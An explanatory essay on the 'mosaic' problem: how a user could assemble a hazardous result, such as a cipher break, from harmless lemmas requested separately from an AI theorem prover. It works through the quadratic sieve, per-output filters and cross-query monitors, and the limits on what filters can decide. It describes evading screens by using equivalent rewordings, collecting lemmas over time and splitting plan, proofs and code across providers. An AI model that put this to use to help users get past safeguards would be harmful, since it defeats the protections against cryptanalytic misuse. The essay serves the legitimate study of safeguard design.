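# Combining harmless lemmas from an AI theorem prover into a hazardous result

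## Theorem provers, lemmas and output filters

An AI theorem prover is a computer system that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof of it, often in a form that another program can check. Mathematicians usually prove a large theorem by first proving smaller statements, called lemmas, and then deriving the theorem from them. The user of a prover can likewise request the lemmas one at a time. A lemma on its own is usually ordinary mathematics, but a few theorems and algorithms are hazardous results, meaning that they would let someone who has them do serious harm. The clearest example is a fast method for breaking a widely used cipher.

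Aggregation means combining separately obtained lemmas into a result that none of them contains. A prover might refuse to produce a hazardous result on request but still give the same person, over several weeks, every lemma needed to derive it. This is also called the mosaic problem, a name that comes from American intelligence and secrecy law. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Judge Robb compared foreign intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which analysts fit thousands of innocuous-looking pieces together until the whole becomes visible. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called the idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact and noted that people mostly use it as an argument in legal disputes over national-security information.

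### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can verify every step. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, does this checking and is a couple of thousand lines long, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Current provers pair this proof checker with a language model. The model proposes a step or a whole proof, Lean runs it and returns either the new state of the problem or an error message, and a search procedure uses that feedback to choose the next attempt. Nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel re-checks the finished proof. This works because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The model can also draw on earlier results in Mathlib, Lean's public library, which held 283,067 theorems in July 2026.

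The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes its statement. The lecture gives the example of a theorem that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts it, although it gives no information about primes. The lecture uses the example to warn about bad translations from ordinary mathematics into Lean, but the same limit matters for misuse. The kernel does not check why someone wanted a proof or how the statement will be used, so it accepts a valid proof of a lemma that helps break a cipher just as it accepts a valid proof of a textbook exercise.

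### How a prover splits a goal

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that splits a theorem into lemmas. Given the formal statement of the theorem, the system writes a "blueprint", a dependency graph whose nodes are definitions and lemmas and whose arrows record which other nodes each proof may use. Separate runs of the prover then work on all the lemmas in parallel. From the graph, each run receives only its own lemma and the statements on which that lemma depends. If a run can't prove its lemma, it returns either a proof that the lemma is false or a diagnosis of the difficulty, often with a list of easier helper lemmas. Another model then revises the graph to address the failure, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs. The cycle repeats until every node has a proof or the budget runs out.

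A problem from the 1985 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, shows what these lemmas can look like. One lemma in its graph stated that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover exhausted its budget on this lemma and proposed a split into cases. With at most two nonzero coefficients, the polynomial is either X⁵, whose only root is 0, or X⁵ + aXᵏ with a nonzero and k between 0 and 4. If k is 2 or more, X² divides the polynomial and 0 is a repeated root. If k is 0, the polynomial X⁵ + a has at most one integer root. If k is 1, it factors as X(X⁴ + a) and has at most three. The revised graph gave each case its own lemma, and the prover proved every new lemma on the next pass. Someone who saw only the lemma that X⁵ + a has at most one integer root could not tell what it was for.

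On PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam competition problems written in Lean, the system solved 75.6% in a single run for a total of $294. The splitting accounts for a good part of this result. On a sample of 200 problems, the full system solved 76.0%, while the same language model with the same kind of access to Lean and library search, but without a graph, solved 54.5%.

The plan can also be the part that is hard to obtain. Chung and colleagues chose nine problems that their system had failed to solve in four to twelve runs each. They then gave the system a proof of each in ordinary language, written by a different model, as a guide for drawing the graph, and it solved all nine. A user who wants to combine lemmas also needs a plan, since somebody has to know which lemmas to ask for. That offers some protection, but the nine problems suggest it is limited, because the plan and the proofs came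 from different systems and the prover needed only the pieces.

Good engineering also makes each lemma stand alone. Chung and colleagues instruct their graph-building model to write lemmas that each need at most one or two new ideas and state every hypothesis, so that nothing depends on the surrounding context. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) prompts a model to put all the logic into the lemmas and to make the final combination "as trivial as possible". Self-contained requests with no stated purpose are therefore normal for a prover, and the step a user would have to do alone, combining the lemmas, may well be easy.

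The prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) stores a note with each lemma that lists the other lemmas its proof depends on, the library results it uses and the theorems that use it. A company that runs the whole project on its own machines can therefore look up what each lemma is for. If the user splits the project into lemmas instead, the company receives the lemmas but not the connections between them, which stay in the user's notes.

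### Why mathematics seemed a safe confinement

Several writers on AI safety have treated mathematics as one of the less dangerous tasks for a very capable system, partly because it requires little knowledge of people or the wider world. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that a system with accurate models of people is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. Such a system is also harder to audit, they wrote, since it may know what the auditor likes and answer accordingly. They gave theorem proving as an example of a task that people can specify without reference to human beings. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discussed STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and to use tools that inspect its internal workings to confirm that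 it considers nothing else. Hubinger warned that a model that never considers anything outside its sandbox could still create other models that do.

The rest of the case concerns the system's output. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* sketches a "theorem proving oracle" that can act on the world only through its answers. It receives a statement and finds a proof, a disproof or nothing. An automatic checker examines the result, and the people outside learn only which of the three it was. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a valid disproof, so the system has almost no room to choose an answer that serves its own aims. However, each run yields at most about one bit of information, which the essay concedes is far too little to be practical. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes broader use of the fact that people can validate a proof whatever the goals of the AI that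 wrote it.

These arguments deal with a system that has bad aims and do not cover a user who has them. The early reply was that some answers are dangerous to know. Even a perfectly honest prover with no concept of people would still give a user an answer that breaks a cipher. The proponents conceded part of this. Kumar and Garrabrant did not think it obvious that access to a superintelligent system for such tasks would lead to a good future, whether everyone had it or only a few. Hubinger worried that technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

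Working provers also reveal far more than the imagined oracle. Aristotle, a prover that the company Harmonic runs as an online service, returns the complete proof as a file once the kernel has accepted it. The kernel's check is as useful to an attacker as to an honest user. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, and that experts lose much time telling them apart. Such false results would be a serious problem for someone combining many lemmas. If each of twenty lemmas had an independent 5% chance of being false, all twenty would be true only about 36% of the time. This risk does not accumulate with lemmas that the kernel has accepted, provided that their statements mean what the user thinks they mean.

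### Why cryptanalysis is the clearest hazard

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers, signatures and other cryptographic schemes. An attack on a cipher is a piece of mathematics, and a person who has it needs only a computer, and sometimes intercepted data, to use it. Much other dangerous knowledge can't hurt anyone without materials, equipment and practical skill.

The exposure is greatest in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. As Green explains, it requires a calculation that is fast in one direction and slow in the other, with a "trapdoor" that lets one party reverse it. People have found only a handful of mathematical objects that behave like this. Anyone who could quickly factor the product of two large primes could break RSA, the best-known scheme. Other schemes rely on discrete logarithms over elliptic curves,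 on lattices or on error-correcting codes. Nobody has proved that these problems have no fast solution, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain. A theorem that supplied a fast method for one of them would immediately remove the security of every scheme that depends on it. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic located "in the underlying mathematics" of schemes that protect the internet, and both companies have begun to restrict what their models will help with.

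The hazard is narrower for symmetric ciphers, in which both parties hold the same key, because they have no such tidy core. Designers make them messy on purpose, and Green doubts that much more machine reasoning will be enough to untangle them. An attack must also be practical to run. In July 2026, an Anthropic model found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard symmetric cipher, that takes 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. This is a real advance for specialists, but it requires too much computation to be useful to a thief. A proof may even show that a fast algorithm exists without giving one, since Lean's standard axioms allow that kind of argument. A hazardous result in cryptanalysis is therefore a method that someone could run in practice against a scheme in use.

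### Filters and monitors

A company that offers a prover to the public can screen its answers before users see them. The simplest screen is a per-output filter, a function f(q, a) that allows or blocks each answer a based only on that answer and the request q. The filter may be skilled enough at mathematics to recognise an attack on RSA in the most obscure notation, but it has no memory of earlier requests or answers. It also has to check more than proofs. Goedel-Architect disproved at least one proposed lemma on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, and its reports on failed lemmas contain suggested decompositions. The system uses these reports in its own planning stage, so a company that passed them on to users would be giving out parts of a plan as well as parts of a proof.

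A cross-query monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to evaluate new ones. It is a function m(q₁, a₁, …, qₜ, aₜ) of all the queries and answers so far, so its verdict on the twentieth lemma can depend on the previous nineteen. The record might cover one conversation, one account or all the company's customers. If it covers only one account, the monitor can't connect a user's requests from that account with those from a second one.

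Either kind of screen will sometimes stop an honest mathematician. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the screen blocks or flags. Even a low rate can be a serious problem when attackers are rare, because most alarms will be false. Suppose that a prover receives a million requests a day, ten of them from attackers, and that a screen catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also stop about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. For a cross-query monitor, it also matters whether the rate is measured per request or per user. If the rate is one in 10,000 per request and errors are independent, a mathematician who sends a thousand requests has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Long projects in Lean involve this kind of heavy use.

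Tightening a screen to catch more attackers usually raises this rate, so a claim that a screen catches aggregation means little unless it includes the rate. Can a per-output filter catch aggregation at all if honest users also want every lemma? What information about the mathematics and the user would a cross-query monitor need to catch aggregation without blocking the prover's intended users?

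## How harmless lemmas combine: factoring a number with textbook results

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and RSA encryption relies on this being hard. In 1981 Carl Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve, which became the leading method for factoring large numbers of no special form until a successor overtook it in 1996. Its core is four lemmas that undergraduates learn, none of which can break encryption on its own. The method is a safe example of aggregation because it has been public for decades and today's RSA keys are far too long for it to break.

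### Factoring 1649

The obvious way to factor a number N is trial division, or trying each possible divisor in turn. If N is the product of two primes of similar size, this takes about √N steps. That is already an enormous calculation when N has thirty digits, as Pomerance (2008) explains in *Smooth numbers and the quadratic sieve*.

Algebra sometimes offers a shortcut. The number 8051 equals 90² − 7², so it factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. To try the same trick on 1649, take the squares just above it and subtract:

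- 41² − 1649 = 32
- 42² − 1649 = 115
- 43² − 1649 = 200

None of the results is a square, and the search would have to continue to 57² − 1649 = 40². In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a way to stop earlier, as Pomerance (1996) recounts in *A Tale of Two Sieves*. He looked for two squares whose difference is any multiple of N, not just N itself. Two such squares agree modulo N, meaning they leave the same remainder when divided by N.

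The list above contains what Kraitchik's idea needs. In it, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80², so the square of 41 × 43 agrees with 80² modulo 1649. The product 41 × 43 is 1763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² agree modulo 1649, and their difference is 6596 = 4 × 1649.

This means that 1649 divides (114 − 80)(114 + 80), or 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194 alone, so it must share a factor greater than 1 with each. The shared factor with 34 is the greatest common divisor (gcd) of 34 and 1649. Dividing 1649 by 34 leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 divides 34 exactly, so the gcd is 17. Dividing 1649 by 17 then gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

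### The four lemmas

**The squares lemma.** If x² and y² agree modulo N, and x agrees with neither y nor −y modulo N, then gcd(x − y, N) is a proper factor of N, meaning a factor other than 1 and N. The proof uses the fact that N divides (x − y)(x + y). If the gcd were N, then N would divide x − y, and if it were 1, then N would divide x + y, but the hypothesis excludes both. When N is odd and has at least two different prime factors, at least half of the pairs whose squares agree modulo N and that share no factor with N satisfy the condition, so a user whose pair fails can make another.

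**The smoothness lemma.** Numbers with only small prime factors are common enough to find. A number is B-smooth if none of its prime factors exceeds B. Of the numbers up to a large X, about 30% have no prime factor above √X. The share with no prime factor above the u-th root of X falls roughly like u⁻ᵘ, so for the fifth root it is about one in 3,000. Smooth numbers matter because they are easy to combine into squares. The numbers 32 and 200 have only 2 and 5 as prime factors, whereas 115 is 5 × 23, so using it would require another multiple of 23 on the list.

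**The dependence lemma.** Over the field with two elements, 0 and 1, any collection of more than k vectors in k dimensions contains a non-empty subset that sums to zero. This replaces the lucky guess that 32 and 200 belong together. Write each smooth number as a list of the exponents in its prime factorisation, and keep only whether each exponent is even (0) or odd (1). A product is a square exactly when all its exponents are even, so a subset that sums to zero is a set of numbers whose product is a square. Kraitchik's method applied to N = 2041 gives a case that is harder to spot by eye:

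| Number | Factorisation | Odd exponents at 2, 3, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 × 5² | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Each column contains an even number of 1s, so the product of all four numbers is a square, 50,400². No two or three of them have a square product. The lemma guarantees that such a subset exists once there are more smooth numbers than primes up to B, and row reduction, which is taught in a first linear algebra course, finds it. Without row reduction, the user would have to search through exponentially many subsets.

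**Euclid's algorithm** computes the gcd of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with its remainder on division by the smaller. The method is over two thousand years old. On a computer, it takes about as long as multiplying the two numbers.

Together these give a procedure for any suitable N. The user collects smooth values of x² − N, finds a subset whose product is a square, and takes a gcd. The sieve in the method's name speeds up the collecting. For any prime p, the values of x for which p divides x² − N recur at regular intervals. With N = 1649 and p = 7, these are the x that leave a remainder of 2 or 5 when divided by 7. A program can therefore mark all the multiples of 7 in a long list of values of x² − N without testing each one, and do the same for every other small prime.

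With trial division of each candidate, the method takes about exp(√(2 log N log log N)) steps. The sieve reduces this to about exp(√(log N log log N)). For a 100-digit N, ignoring lower-order terms, that cuts the work from about 5 × 10²¹ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Trial division of N itself would take about 10⁵⁰ steps.

### What a filter receives at each request

Suppose that nobody had published the quadratic sieve and that a user asked a prover for its four lemmas on four different days. A per-output filter would have to judge these requests:

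| Request | Where honest users need it |
|---|---|
| If N divides x² − y² but neither x − y nor x + y, show that gcd(x − y, N) lies strictly between 1 and N | A first course in number theory |
| Estimate how many integers up to X have no prime factor above the u-th root of X | A course in analytic number theory |
| Show that k + 1 vectors in k dimensions over the two-element field are linearly dependent | Linear algebra, error-correcting codes |
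| Show that Euclid's algorithm finishes in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits | Discrete mathematics, introductory programming |

Only the squares lemma has any visible connection with factoring, and it is a standard exercise. A filter that refused to prove it would also turn away students who have it as homework. Refusing the dependence lemma would make even less sense, since it is a special case of the theorem that makes "dimension" meaningful. Lean's library Mathlib already contains it, along with Euclid's algorithm. Nor can the filter work out everything that a lemma might lead to, because no program can do that in general.

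Better mathematical judgement would not help here. An expert who saw the request about smooth numbers might well remember that factoring methods use them, but could not tell this user from a student, because a student could send the same request.

### Completion sets and bottleneck lemmas

A completion set is a minimal set of lemmas that, with public knowledge, yields the hazardous result using no more resources than the user has. Minimal means that removing any lemma would make the result unobtainable with those resources. In symbols, let K be public knowledge, H the hazardous result and c the user's resources. A set S is a completion set if K and S together yield H using at most c, but K with any proper subset of S does not.

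The completion set depends on both K and c. Textbooks now contain all four lemmas, so the completion set for the quadratic sieve is empty, and a user needs nothing from a prover. If K instead lacked the four lemmas and the sieve, and H were the factoring of a 100-digit number, a user who could run 10²² steps would need only the four lemmas. A user limited to 10¹⁶ steps would also need the fact about regular intervals that makes the sieve work. For a number as small as 1649, trial division is enough, so the set is empty again. Monitoring for completion sets therefore requires assumptions about the user's computing power and up-to-date knowledge of the literature.

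One result can also have several completion sets. In 1931 D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed replacing the values x² − N with smaller numbers from the continued fraction of √N, which approximates the root by fractions. Their method needs different lemmas at the start but the same ones at the end.

A bottleneck lemma is a lemma that every practical route to the hazardous result must use, so it belongs to every completion set. The squares lemma is almost a bottleneck. The continued-fraction method, the quadratic sieve and its successor all use it as their last step, as does Shor's algorithm, which would factor large numbers on a quantum computer. Hendrik Lenstra's elliptic curve method of 1985 does not use it, but works best when N has a fairly small prime factor, of around 30 digits. So for an RSA key with two large primes, the squares lemma is a bottleneck among the known practical methods,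 though nobody has proved that every fast method must use it.

The smoothness lemma is hard to replace in methods that combine numbers into a square. Pomerance proved that someone drawing random numbers below X until some of them multiply to a square should not expect to succeed after many fewer draws than the smooth-number approach needs. Pomerance writes that smooth numbers "were forced upon us" by the decision to combine numbers into a square.

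Blocking a bottleneck lemma can close every route to the hazardous result, but it is worth doing only if the lemma is hard to prove and few honest users want it. In the factoring example, the squares lemma fails the first condition because it is so easy that a user can prove it without help. Euclid's algorithm fails the second because legitimate RSA software uses an extended form of it to generate keys.

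### Where the hazard sits

A single lemma could be hazardous by itself, though none of the quadratic sieve's lemmas is. If a prover returned an explicit algorithm that quickly factors any number, with a proof that it works, that answer alone would break RSA. A filter that checks each output separately could in principle catch it, because that output contains everything harmful.

Historically, much of the power of factoring methods came from working out how to combine the lemmas. Euclid's algorithm had existed for two millennia before Kraitchik found this use for it. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison then found a systematic way to choose the right numbers, which Pomerance describes as "at heart only linear algebra". In the late 1970s Richard Schroeppel worked out, in unpublished letters, how long such methods should take. From that analysis Pomerance saw which steps took the most time, and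 he arrived at the sieve without running any numerical experiments.

An idea of this kind can be very short and need not be a theorem. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter about factoring certain special numbers using algebraic number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding roots of polynomials. The next summer, on a flight to a conference, Pomerance estimated how fast the method would be if someone could make it work for all numbers. He found that the exponent would contain roughly the cube root of log N instead of the square root, a huge improvement for large N. His estimate rested on what he calls optimistic assumptions, and the algorithm did not yet exist. By 1990 Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had resolved the remaining difficulties, producing the general number field sieve. A filter that checked only for dangerous theorems would not have stopped the calculation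 that showed the project was worthwhile.

The hazard can also come from the engineering that follows. In the early 1980s Jim Davis and Diane Holdridge programmed the quadratic sieve on a Cray supercomputer at Sandia Laboratories and soon began setting factoring records. Davis found a way to switch to a new polynomial whenever the values of the old one grew too large, which hardly changed the theoretical running time but made the method much more practical. Sandia had to scrap an RSA chip that another of its teams had recently built, because the chip's security depended on nobody being able to factor numbers of about 100 digits. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a version of the quadratic sieve for graphics processors (GPUs), now factors a 100-digit number in 85 seconds on a consumer card.

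### The factoring record of 2026

The current public record is almost entirely a feat of engineering. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number of 270 digits from an old public challenge. It was the second record in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

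The factorization used the general number field sieve, not the quadratic sieve. The quadratic sieve is faster for numbers below about 120 digits, according to lecture slides from the French master's programme MPRI (2012). *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous website that tracks factoring records, says the software was a GPU version of the open-source program CADO-NFS. It reports that the computation took about 30 GPU-years, spread over ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, and describes the result as faster engineering with no new mathematics.

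Like the older method, the newer one collects smooth numbers, uses linear algebra to combine them into squares and finishes with a gcd. It is faster because the numbers it needs to be smooth are much smaller, and smaller numbers are more often smooth. It also needs a good deal of extra algebra to ensure that the products are squares in a less familiar number system.

The textbook steps were very large for the previous record, the 862-bit RSA-260. Eric Lu of Cognition factored it on September 3, with the company's Devin coding agents helping to write and tune the GPU programs. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, which are used to build the squares, and that 8.3 billion of them were distinct. The dependence lemma then applied to a matrix with about 656 million rows. The whole computation took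 about 4,900 GPU-days, more than three quarters of them for sieving, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best publicly known technique. Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the record before that, the 829-bit RSA-250, took roughly 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors in 2020.

None of this threatens the 2048-bit keys in common use. By the tracking website's extrapolation, a 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, while an old 1024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

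The two September records needed no new lemma, so a filter on a theorem prover would have had nothing to examine.

### What the prover supplies and what the user must bring

A theorem prover supplies lemmas, so it supplies the whole hazard when one lemma is hazardous by itself. If the hazard comes from combining lemmas or from the engineering, the user must get that part from another source, such as their own expertise, published papers or another AI system.

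How much protection this gives depends on how good the other systems are. The mathematician Brian Lawrence tried OpenAI's coding agent Codex on this method, and his *quadratic sieve* reports that it could do every step of the calculation but not the full analysis "with any degree of autonomy". He had difficulty getting it to divide its effort among programming, gathering data and theory. This is one person's experience with one agent, and the September records show that agents can already do much of the engineering under an expert's direction. The plan can also come from another AI system, as it did for Goedel-Architect's nine hard problems. A user could get the plan, the proofs and the code from three different companies, none of which would see the other two parts.

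### Why mathematics is unusually easy to aggregate

Unlike chemical ingredients, mathematical lemmas can be reused. A proof of the dependence lemma works for every N and for every later method that needs it. The quadratic sieve, and later the number field sieve, reused the same lemmas as the continued-fraction method. A user can therefore collect lemmas over a long period, or take some from other people's projects, before having any definite plan for them.

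A lemma also has many equivalent forms, some of which look unrelated to its use. The dependence lemma is equivalent to a puzzle about committees. If a club with k members has more than k different committees, then some non-empty selection of the committees includes every member an even number of times. The squares lemma has a version in abstract algebra. If a² = b² in a commutative ring and a is neither b nor −b, then a − b is a zero divisor. This version mentions neither factoring nor whole numbers, but a student could derive the original from it in a few lines. Matching the wording of requests against a list of sensitive lemmas will therefore miss many equivalent forms.

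Lemmas can also be combined without losing certainty. Ten correct proofs combine into a proof that is as certain as each of them, whereas a ten-step chemical synthesis with an 80% yield at each step leaves about 11% of the product. A user can even do without some of the proofs. The estimated running time of the quadratic sieve assumes that the values x² − N are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. This remains unproved, but the sieve still factors numbers in practice. An attacker can likewise use a plausible conjecture in place of a lemma that a prover refuses to prove, and see whether the attack works.

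That is possible because the user can check the finished result at home. Pomerance observes that anyone can easily check a claimed factor, so a factoring method can be used without a proof that it works in general. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the two 135-digit primes beside their product, and a laptop can multiply them in an instant. Someone who factors a key in secret can check the result the same way. Because the user does the final combination and tests it on their own machine, the company that runs the prover never receives the one request that would have revealed what the lemmas were for.

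## What can be proved about filters that judge one output at a time

### The honest-user argument

A per-output filter must give the same verdict on the same request and answer, whoever sent the request. Suppose honest users also want every lemma in a completion set for a hazardous result. The filter must either block at least one of these lemmas, which denies it to honest users, or allow them all, which lets an attacker collect the whole set. A more skilful filter would have the same problem, because nothing in the request or the answer distinguishes the attacker from an honest user.

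The argument assumes that the filter sees only the current request and answer, that the attacker words each request as an honest user would, and that honest users want every lemma in at least one completion set. One set is enough because the attacker can choose which to collect. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about language models in general and conclude that better classification of the current request cannot remove the ambiguity. They also collected 11,393 matched benign requests, meaning honest users' requests for something that an attacker also needs. These requests are for the 365 pieces of functionality required by 91 harmful tasks that language models refuse. So the assumption about what honest users want can hold for many tasks, although the benchmark does not measure how often they send such requests.

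Making a filter's decisions partly random does not help much. Suppose a filter blocks each request for a lemma with 20% probability. An attacker who needs twenty lemmas and asks once for each would get them all only about 1% of the time. But a filter without memory cannot stop the attacker from asking again, and on average 25 requests would be enough to collect all twenty. The filter would also block one in five requests from honest users.

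*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest formal example of the problem. It has three items, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. A user with only one of the two cannot obtain f, so checking each item separately cannot guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades.

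### When blocking a lemma works

The assumption about honest demand is the one most likely to fail. A filter that always blocks certain lemmas will stop the attacker if its list includes at least one lemma from every completion set. Suppose the only completion sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and honest users send 1,000 requests a day for A, three for B and two for C. Blocking either A alone or both B and C would stop the attacker, but the first option would refuse 1,000 honest requests a day and the second only five. If honest users rarely requested A, blocking it alone would be the obvious choice.

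The lemma only has to be rare among honest users' requests, even if it is useful to some of them. Suppose attackers send ten requests a day, all for the same lemma. If one honest user a day also requests it, ten of the eleven blocked requests come from attackers. If 1,000 honest users request it, only about 1% of the blocked requests come from attackers.

A company that wants to use this exception must already know the hazardous result and every practical route to it, which is difficult when the danger is an attack that nobody has published. Its filter must recognise the bottleneck lemma in all its equivalent forms. The lemma must also be hard to split, because a specialised lemma may follow from several ordinary ones that a user could request instead. Goedel-Architect routinely splits lemmas that are too hard to prove in one piece. An attacker may also learn from a refusal which lemma is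 worth pursuing elsewhere.

### Can a filter work out where a lemma leads?

A filter that tries to work out for itself whether a lemma leads to a hazardous theorem cannot succeed in every case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can take any statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics, and always decide correctly whether it has a proof. Turing showed how to write, for any program, a statement that has a proof exactly when the program eventually stops. A method for deciding provability would therefore decide which programs stop. No method can do that, because someone could write a program that uses the method to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite.

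Let K be known mathematics, L the lemma and H the hazardous theorem. K and L together prove H exactly when K alone proves "L implies H", so the filter has to determine whether a statement is provable from K. If K includes ordinary arithmetic, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

This result matters less for a theorem prover than it seems to, because every lemma the prover returns already follows from K. K and L together therefore prove exactly the same theorems as K alone. If H can be proved using L, it could already be proved without it, so the lemma changes only how much work the user must do to find a proof.

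The useful question is therefore whether K and L give a proof of H that is short enough to find. Limiting the length makes this question decidable, since a program can try every string of up to n symbols. With 50 symbols and n = 100, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings. Even a lemma that supplied only ten of the hundred symbols would reduce this blind search by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, reproduced in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Kurt Gödel asked how much a program could improve on blind search for a proof. He thought it quite possible that the time needed would grow only in proportion to the proof's length n, or to n². A machine that achieved this, he wrote, could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem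 is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which lacks "for all" and "there exists".

NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, as Lean's kernel checks a proof. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every other problem in the class. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP question, and most researchers suspect that none does, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). The result also depends on measuring a proof's length in symbols. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) showed that in the sequent calculus, another standard system of logic, the problem becomes undecidable again if the limit applies to the number of lines, because a line can be any length.

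NP-completeness does not show that the filter's task takes exponential time. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, does take exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, Lean-checked refutation of this "exponential time hypothesis", and Anthropic announced one of its own. OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT calls the result theoretical but says it could make computing much more efficient in many settings. The result does not immediately give a fast search for proofs, because translating a question about proofs into 3-SAT makes the problem larger, which may cancel the gain.

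### What these limits leave open

Both results concern the worst case. They show that no method can be right about every lemma and that, even when only short proofs are considered, no fast method can be unless P = NP. A filter could still be right about nearly all the lemmas that people actually request. Quanta Magazine treats how often hard problems are hard as a separate question. Buss argued against Gödel's optimism partly on the ground that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. AI provers such as Goedel-Architect have made that premise less certain.

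A company could therefore use a prover as its filter. Before releasing a lemma, it could check whether a second copy of the prover can use the lemma to derive anything on a list of hazardous theorems. This might well catch a lemma that almost completes an attack. It would be much less likely to catch one lemma out of twenty, since H would still be many steps away without the other nineteen. The user may also already have a plan for combining the lemmas, which the filter would have to discover.

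The task would be much easier if someone had listed every rule of the form "these lemmas together give that result". Spera shows that a program could then find everything that follows from a given set of lemmas in time proportional to the size of the list. A program could also quickly decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set, the counterpart of a completion set. It would check that the whole set reaches the forbidden result and that the set no longer does so when any one member is removed, which takes 21 fast calculations for a set of twenty lemmas. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast method unless P = NP, therefore appears to be mistaken.

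Listing all the completion sets can still be impractical. If an attack has twenty steps and either of two lemmas would work for each step, there are 2²⁰ completion sets, or about a million. Also, nobody has the full list of rules in mathematics, because finding out which lemmas combine into something new is a large part of research.

Even a filter that could foresee every consequence of a lemma would still face the honest-user argument, as the textbook lemmas for factoring showed.

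### Permissible pieces of an impermissible whole

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied semantic censorship, their term for filtering outputs by meaning. They started from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to other properties of what programs do. No program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot reliably decide whether an arbitrary program is malware or a working attack on a cipher.

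They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but offer virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. Virus scanners are still useful even though they miss some viruses. A prover's filter also has an advantage over a virus scanner, because the company can refuse to release any program that lacks a machine-checked proof of what it does. The filter can then read the proved statement instead of inferring the program's behaviour from its code.

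Another theorem in the paper concerns users who can decode an output with a rule the filter does not have. If the filter must treat a coded message exactly like the original, it has to allow everything or nothing, because for any harmless string, some rule will turn it into a harmful one. This standard is very demanding because it covers even rules made to fit a particular string. Such a rule can contain all the harmful content, in which case the model has supplied nothing.

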